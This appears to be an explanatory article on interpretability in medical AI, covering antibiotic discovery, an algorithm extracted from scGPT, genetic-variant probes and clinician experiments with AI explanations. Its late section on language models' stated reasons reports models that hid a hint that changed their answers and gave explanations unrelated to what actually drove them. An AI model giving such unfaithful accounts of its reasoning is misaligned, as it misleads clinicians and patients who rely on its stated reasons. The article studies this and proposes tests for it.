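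Development after that was slower. According to the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, the team passed its findings to Phare Bio, a nonprofit Collins helped found, for further study of the compounds' chemistry and possible clinical use. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Phare Bio Awarded Up To $27M from ARPA-H* describes later funding from a US government health research agency and a shift towards AI that designs new molecules. Phare Bio aims to have 15 antibiotics in preclinical development by 2030.

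However, MTEC's *Phare Bio*, a profile of the organisation, lists *Acinetobacter baumannii*, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. These bacteria are Gram-negative, meaning they have an extra outer membrane, while the 2023 class works against Gram-positive bacteria such as *S. aureus*. The funding is therefore not evidence that the 2023 compounds are close to human trials.

### An algorithm copied out of scGPT

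Researchers can also try to turn what a model has learned into a tool. In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov describes a small algorithm extracted from scGPT that arranges blood cells by how far they have developed from stem cells.

He found it by automated search. One AI agent proposed and tested hypotheses about structure inside scGPT while another tried to reject them. Each hypothesis had to pass thresholds set in advance, including a permutation test at p ≤ 0.001. Dozens failed before one about blood development passed. Because so many hypotheses were tested, the later tests on other cells matter more than passing the thresholds.

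The extraction has three stages. The first copies weights from scGPT's attention heads without changing them. For a cell x, given as a list of 1,200 values, one per gene, it computes

f(x) = [xA₁ − xA₂ ; xA₂ − xA₃]

where A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the average weight matrices of the early, middle and late layers. The result records how the treatment of the cell changes from one part of the network to the next. In the second stage, a small trained component reduces these 2,400 numbers to 10, so that the distances between cells match the number of developmental steps that separate them. The third adds a simple classifier for each task.

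The largest test used 564,253 cells from 21 donors. These cells came from Tabula Sapiens, which also supplied the training cells, although Kendiukhov calls the panel external. He excluded the cells used in training, but the panel may still include other cells from the same people. A separate panel of immune cells from seven cohorts is more independent. In that panel, without retraining, the distances had a correlation of 0.50 with the developmental distances. A small panel of lung cells did not meet his thresholds.

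The table compares the version trained on individual cells with the best of seven ordinary methods on each task.

| Task and measure | Extracted algorithm | Best ordinary method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering cells by development (absolute correlation) | 0.439 | 0.331 (Palantir) |
| Separating CD4 from CD8 T cells (AUROC) | 0.867 | 0.849 (scVI) |
| Separating monocytes from macrophages (AUROC) | 0.951 | 0.947 (Scanpy-DPT) |
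| Naming the developmental stage (balanced accuracy) | 0.552 | 0.567 (raw gene activity) |
| Naming the branch of development (macro-F1) | 0.584 | 0.621 (Palantir) |

The extracted algorithm has a clear advantage in ordering the cells, but the scoring method inflates its score of 0.439. An ordering can run forwards or backwards, so Kendiukhov ignored the sign of each donor's correlation. If two donors gave 0.6 and −0.2, their average would be 0.2 with the signs and 0.4 without them. Raw gene activity averaged −0.044 with the signs, which means it gave no consistent order, yet it scored 0.266 without them. The extracted algorithm's score with the signs was 0.249, which is modest but still the best result.

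The comparison also favours the algorithm because its second stage learned from the known stages of blood development, and the test measured agreement with those same stages. Methods such as Palantir and PCA had no such training. As a control, Kendiukhov trained a small neural network on raw gene activity. It was better than the extracted algorithm at naming stages (about 0.50 against 0.468) but worse at separating the two kinds of T cell (0.828 against 0.856). This suggests that scGPT's weights contribute something to fine distinctions. To find out whether they also improve the ordering, he would need to train the second stage on raw gene activity and compare the two orderings.

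A version of the algorithm with a single attention head takes up 5.9 megabytes, and a compressed version only 0.73. Four components account for 66% of the effect of ablation, and their genes correspond to T cells, B cells, granulocytes, and monocytes and macrophages. Biologists already knew these lineages, so the result is a new tool but does not confirm a new fact about blood.

### Explaining variants with Mayo Clinic

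Goodfire's other medical project concerns inherited disease. When a laboratory sequences the DNA of a child with an unexplained illness, it often finds a variant that nobody can classify as harmful or harmless. *EVEE*, a preprint on the project, notes that most observed variants are in this uncertain class. Goodfire announced its collaboration with Mayo Clinic as a search for what genomic models have learned, including new biomarkers. Mayo Clinic declared a financial interest in the technology.

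Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes a probe on the DNA model Evo 2. The probe compares the embeddings of the normal and the altered sequence and predicts whether the change causes disease. It reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants from ClinVar, a public database, and, without further training, 0.991 on short insertions and deletions.

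ClinVar's labels are expert judgements rather than laboratory results. Experts often take earlier computer predictions into account, so a new predictor may partly be reproducing old ones. The labels also cover only variants that experts could classify, and the roughly 2 million uncertain ones may be harder to predict. A better check is the team's comparison with experiments that had measured the effects of many mutations in four genes, including BRCA1 and BRCA2. Goodfire reports that the probe also worked on these data. The experiments were already complete, so this was not a prospective test.

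The team explains a prediction using further probes for known elements of the genome, such as splice sites, where a cell cuts and rejoins a gene's message. If the splice-site probe scores the normal sequence high and the altered sequence low, the variant may disrupt splicing. A language model then turns the changes in probe scores into prose. Another language model graded the explanations for 154 well-studied variants at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the probe results. This suggests that the probes supplied useful information, but the grades are a language model's judgement, and explanations of less-studied variants may not be as good.

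Goodfire says the explanations are hypotheses that need expert review and experiments, and that its probes can find only mechanisms biologists already know. The splicing claims would be fairly easy to test. A laboratory could choose 100 variants of uncertain significance with a strong predicted effect on splicing and 100 with no predicted effect, put them into cells without telling the technicians which group each came from, and measure how the cells splice the RNA.

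### Whether ordinary statistics would have found the same things

The Alzheimer's study does not establish that Goodfire can deliver the "results that do not surface from outputs alone" that it promises customers on its *Life Sciences* page. Researchers had used fragment lengths to detect cancer since at least 2019, and anyone with sequencing data can calculate them. A statistician with the same 81 samples and no access to Pleiades could have computed length, methylation and cell types, run the same selection on each, and built much the same model.

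Goodfire makes a narrower claim in the study itself, that interpretability is "a tool for hypothesis triage". Nobody had systematically applied fragment lengths to Alzheimer's, and studying Pleiades gave the team a reason to try them. Such a hint is more useful when researchers must choose among hundreds of types of signal or when each test is expensive. Here the team compared only three types, all from data it already had, so the study cannot show how much work the hint saved.

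Before the antibiotic study, Collins's laboratory found another antibiotic candidate, halicin, with a graph neural network and no explanation. Halicin was also unlike known antibiotics, with a structural similarity of only about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*. This shows that a model can find an unusual active compound without an explanation, although the review regards the move from unexplained to explained models as an important step towards clinical use. In the later study, the rationales helped the team see which compounds belonged to a common class, but chemists can also use standard software to group high-scoring compounds by shared structure.

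None of these projects has yet produced a new biological fact that an experiment confirmed and an ordinary analysis of the same data demonstrably missed. That may be because hardly anyone has made the comparison. Prima Mente could make it by giving the original 81 samples to two teams, only one of which could examine Pleiades, and then testing their findings in its larger cohorts. Each team would submit its ten best candidates before anyone analysed the new patients. If both teams ranked fragment length near the top, examining the model would have added little.

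## What clinicians and patients do with explanations

An explanation that is faithful to the model and correct about the biology may still not help a patient, because the doctor who reads it may make the same decision as before, or a worse one. Researchers test this by comparing the diagnoses people make in similar cases with and without explanations. In most of these experiments, good predictions help clinicians, but adding explanations provides little further benefit. There is also little evidence that explanations help clinicians notice wrong predictions.

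### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

An average over all cases can hide two opposite effects. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, a clinician's accuracy is

A = p·R + (1 − p)·W

where R is her accuracy when the AI is right and W her accuracy when it is wrong. An explanation that simply makes her follow the AI more often raises R and lowers W. If the AI is usually right, A goes up even though she has become worse at catching its mistakes.

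The two best-known experiments are now several years old. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with image explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a model deliberately given a systematic bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in nearly every very old patient.

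Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level when they saw the standard model's predictions and explanations, though part of that gain came from the predictions themselves. With the biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce the harm. Highlighting a region may also be a poor way to reveal a bias like the one in the example, because signs of old age are spread across the whole chest.

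In 2024 Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two types of explanation in an experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI system that was right about six and wrong about two. One group saw boxes around the regions that supported the diagnosis, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the same disease for comparison.

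| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the AI is right in three quarters of cases, the formula gives 75.5% for the boxes and 70.5% for the typical example. The boxes therefore have the higher average, even though they don't help at all when the advice is wrong. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted the advice more quickly, whether or not it was right.

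The difference of 2.5 points in the bottom row could easily be chance. Each physician saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so each group produced about 220 such readings, and the margin of error on the difference is roughly 8 points even if every reading was independent. The experiment also had no group that saw the advice alone, so it cannot show that either explanation was better than none. Three radiologists made the explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how doctors respond to a convincing picture and didn't test whether explanations are faithful to a model.

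### What explanations add to a prediction

The largest recent experiment on brain scans appeared in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) released an early version as *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. In the experiment, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced doctors and trainees looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Everyone read the scans in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right 80% of the time.

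Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that when the annotated advice was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who is right about 80% of scans without AI would be right about 88% with correct annotated advice (odds of 4 to 1 become 7.36 to 1). But this again compares annotated advice with no AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the annotations. The paper gives more direct evidence that the annotations helped, because they made readers less likely to reject correct advice. The annotations did not save a statistically significant amount of time (1.8 seconds per scan, with an interval that includes zero).

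Gaube and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. This may partly reflect how often the AI was right. If readers rejected 10% of correct advice and accepted 30% of wrong advice, an AI that was right 80% of the time would lead to 8 errors from rejecting correct advice and 6 from accepting wrong advice per 100 scans. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, there would be 6 and 12. Accepting wrong advice is therefore a greater concern for a hospital with a less accurate AI, or with patients unlike those in the experiment.

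Written explanations did better in an experiment on radiology cases. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 US radiologists and gave each 20 difficult cases with CT or MRI images. A control group worked alone. The other groups received advice from GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

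The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the control group (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). The short answer raised it by 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) and the list by 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0), but neither gain was statistically significant. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with the step-by-step reasoning than with the short answer (0.3 to 14.2).

However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly with step-by-step reasoning and 15 with the short answer. One case in 20 can change accuracy by up to 5 points, so the extra correct diagnosis could account for much of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. The step-by-step format kept its advantage in a statistical model that allowed for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It lost the advantage when they looked only at cases where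 GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, and the list did slightly better (95.8% against 94.0%). They point out that the second check leaves out the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), published in its final version by Nature Medicine in August 2026, describes two experiments. In one, 153 primary care physicians listed the likely diagnoses for a skin condition. In the other, 623 lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous. The AI offered a prediction with a confidence level and no explanation, similar images, a heat map, or a language model's explanation in plain words. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the physicians did best with the prediction alone and that the language model's explanations improved their accuracy least.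 He does not give the size of these effects.

Two smaller experiments fit this pattern. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a heat map as well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, gives their accuracy as 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. The increase after the heat map was added was not statistically significant, even though the surgeons were by then seeing each scan for the third time. The heat maps came from SmoothGrad, the method whose maps had differed greatly between two networks trained on the same X-rays, so it is doubtful that the surgeons could have learned much from them.

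The other experiment, now two years old, tested remote screening for strep throat with 121 participants. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that participants found only 10% of the true cases with a standard clinical rule, but 60% to 62% with AI advice. The advice came with the contribution of each symptom, with similar patients, or only with figures on the AI's general performance. The performance figures alone helped about as much as the explanations, despite the paper's title.

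*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in 5, made no difference in 6 and worsened it in 2. This count gives small and large experiments equal weight and combines heat maps with text explanations, but it shows that explanations do not always improve performance.

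### Trust and justified trust

Many studies measure trust instead of accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a 2024 review, found that explanations were associated with more trust in 4 of 7 studies of medical imaging. In one of them, 70% of the pathologists surveyed agreed that an explanation had increased their trust. This increase isn't necessarily an improvement, because the pathologists might also have trusted wrong predictions more.

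Trust is justified to the extent that it depends on whether the AI is right. A simple measure is

J = (share of right advice followed) − (share of wrong advice followed)

Appropriate reliance can be scored so that a doctor who accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong gets 1, while a doctor who follows all advice or none gets 0. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues developed their own measure of appropriate reliance for clinicians who estimate the age of a fetus from images, and kept it separate from trust and performance.

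Spitzer and colleagues published the figures needed to calculate J. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's.

| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
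| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

When the explanation was wrong, J was 0.64 for the step-by-step reasoning, 0.51 for the short answer and −0.05 for the list. The list seems to have been harmful. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named options made radiologists less likely to think of a sixth. Some of the difference may come from the cases, since GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in seven cases with the list but gave a wrong one in only four with step-by-step reasoning. A radiologist may also have reached the same wrong diagnosis without help.

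The team concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify errors. That is true in comparison with the list, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the short answer (30.4% against 25.0% to 30.6%). J was higher with step-by-step reasoning because they accepted more of the right advice. They even accepted 94.0% of the right diagnoses that came with a wrong explanation, so they were probably judging the diagnosis against the images and paying less attention to the argument for it.

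Lay people have no diagnosis of their own to compare with the AI's. In the dermatology experiments, every kind of AI support made them more accurate, mostly by helping them recognise harmless moles. But they improved by deferring to the AI, and they deferred most when a language model explained its answer. Its explanations also made them more confident in their wrong answers, and participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

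Ghassemi, one of the senior researchers, told Zewe that a wrong model hurt lay people's performance more than a right one helped it. If wrong advice lowers accuracy twice as much as right advice raises it, an AI has to be right in more than two thirds of cases to improve accuracy overall. The team's model met that standard for moles, but a general chatbot may not meet it for rashes. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the lead author says he would like such tools to send patients to the doctor with their observations, their remaining uncertainties and a list of questions.

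### What people say they want

Clinicians mostly ask for explanations they can act on. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance measures. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output within their existing work, which is close to the AMA's requirement that a clinician be able to act on an explanation. They learned what a system could do partly by experimenting with it. They also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with an AI's errors, a problem no explanation would fix. Eight clinicians are too few to show how common these views are.

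Preferences also depend on who receives the explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used clinical scenarios to study physicians and people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones, which describe what would have led to a different result. For the patient with a 0.69 probability of cancer, the blood model's counterfactual would be that the probability would have been below 0.5 if the share of unusual fragments had been below a third instead of 0.6.

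In an earlier experiment, which the systematic review of medical imaging rates among the most rigorous, 118 non-experts also understood the AI better and trusted it more with counterfactual images than with either of two attribution methods. Anyone with access to the model can also check a counterfactual by changing the input and running the model again. Counterfactuals can still mislead a patient who takes them as advice, because lowering the share of unusual fragments in a blood sample would not remove a tumour.

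People who like mechanistic explanations are not necessarily asking to look inside the network. A reader may like a language model's fluent paragraph about how fluid builds up in failing lungs even if the model's computation involved nothing like that mechanism.

Patients also respond to facts about the device as a whole, which can be given without explaining any individual prediction. Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the information on a label for an AI device. Statements about the device's performance, its regulatory approval, the provider's oversight and the value added by the AI increased the odds that patients would trust the device and intend to use it by a factor of 1.47 to 1.73. Information about data privacy and safety management had less influence. A survey described in the University of Michigan's *The algorithm will see you now?* found similar preferences among US adults, who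 were more likely to choose medical AI if it performed better, had FDA approval and worked with a clinician present.

### The reasons that language models write

Clinical language models can explain their own answers, and patients are more likely to see these explanations than any other kind. A written reason can be medically sound without having influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by changing something in the question and checking whether the stated reasons reflect the change.

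Afolabi and colleagues' hint test pointed models towards a wrong option. An investigator who repeats it should also record the model's answers without the hint, so that she can calculate

disclosure = (switched answers whose reasons mention the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hinted option)

Suppose a model chooses the hinted option on 5 of 100 questions without the hint and on 80 with it, including the original 5. The hint has changed 75 answers. If the explanations for 15 of those answers mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 20%. The investigator has to exclude the original 5 because the model might have chosen the same option anyway, in which case the hint had no effect to disclose.

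In Afolabi and colleagues' test, two of the three commercial models almost never disclosed the hint. Developers have since released new models, and disclosure rates may have risen or fallen. The test has to be repeated for each version a hospital uses.

The second test changes a detail about the patient. An investigator might take a note about a 58-year-old man with chest pain and change only his sex. Suppose the model recommends a heart test for the man and treatment for anxiety for the woman, and both explanations cite the character of the pain. The pain was the same, so it cannot account for the difference. Language models often give different answers to an identical question, so the investigator should run each version many times and count only the changes that exceed this ordinary variation. She should also check whether the altered detail legitimately affects how to interpret something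 the explanation does mention. For example, a haemoglobin level that is normal for a woman may be low for a man, so "low haemoglobin" could be a faithful reason even though it doesn't mention sex.

Researchers can also run this test inside the network. In Ahsan and colleagues' example about depression risk, patching the model's internal representation of the patient's gender changed the answer, but the explanation cited an eviction and alcohol withdrawal, which were in the note both before and after the patch. One example from a small research model is weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial products.

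An unfaithful reason can still be useful. If a model gives a patient's rash and joint pain as its reasons for suggesting lupus, a doctor can assess that argument as she would a colleague's, even if it isn't how the model reached the diagnosis. But as the hint test shows, when the model is wrong, she gets a coherent argument for the wrong diagnosis that omits what actually led the model to it.

### Explanations that expose a wrong prediction

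There is little evidence that any explanation helps clinicians catch errors. Image explanations did not protect clinicians from Jabbour's biased model, and the boxes in Prinster's experiment made no detectable difference when the advice was wrong. Step-by-step text was better than a list of diagnoses but no better than a short answer.

Results are more encouraging when doctors can compare an explanation with something they can see. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes interviews with radiologists who used an AI system to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions on the scan and find local errors, but not mistakes in how the system combined the lesions into a stage. They most trusted a second type, which followed clinical reasoning but took more mental effort to use. A third was abstract and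 hard to read, but it lowered their confidence when they detected an error in the overall decision. Interviews can't show how many errors radiologists would catch with each type in practice. The review that counted 13 studies also mentions experiments in which explanations of wrong advice appropriately reduced clinicians' trust in the AI.

When people see the AI's advice may matter more than how it is explained. In the dermatology experiments, people deferred more to the AI when they saw an explanation before trying to make a diagnosis themselves. The researchers suggest that software should ask for the user's own hypothesis first and then point out other conditions to consider.

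Few experiments test whether the content of an explanation matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a good test, in which the researchers shuffled the reasons for an insulin dose in 10 cases, so that each variable appeared with the wrong contribution, and showed them to clinicians without telling them. If clinicians do equally well with real and shuffled reasons, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. This is the same idea as comparing a network with an untrained copy.

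No trial appears to have given clinicians a mechanistic finding, such as a learned feature or a circuit. The experiments above used heat maps, boxes, similar cases, lists of important variables and text. Nicolson and colleagues came closest. Their model was designed to compare each image with learned prototypes, so its explanation is part of its computation.

A trial of a mechanistic finding would not be hard to design. Suppose investigators had shown that the blood model relies on long fragments, which also build up in samples that stand too long. One group of oncologists would see only the model's probability. A second would also see how much the long fragments had raised the patient's score, and a third would see the same statement with another patient's figures. Some samples would have produced false alarms because they had stood too long, and the investigators would count how often each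 group ordered a new sample before acting.

The main obstacle is the number of wrong predictions needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of wrong advice that doctors follow, each group would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

readings of wrong predictions. If each oncologist read 20 cases, 4 of them wrong, that would take at least 73 oncologists per group, and more in practice because one person's readings tend to resemble each other.
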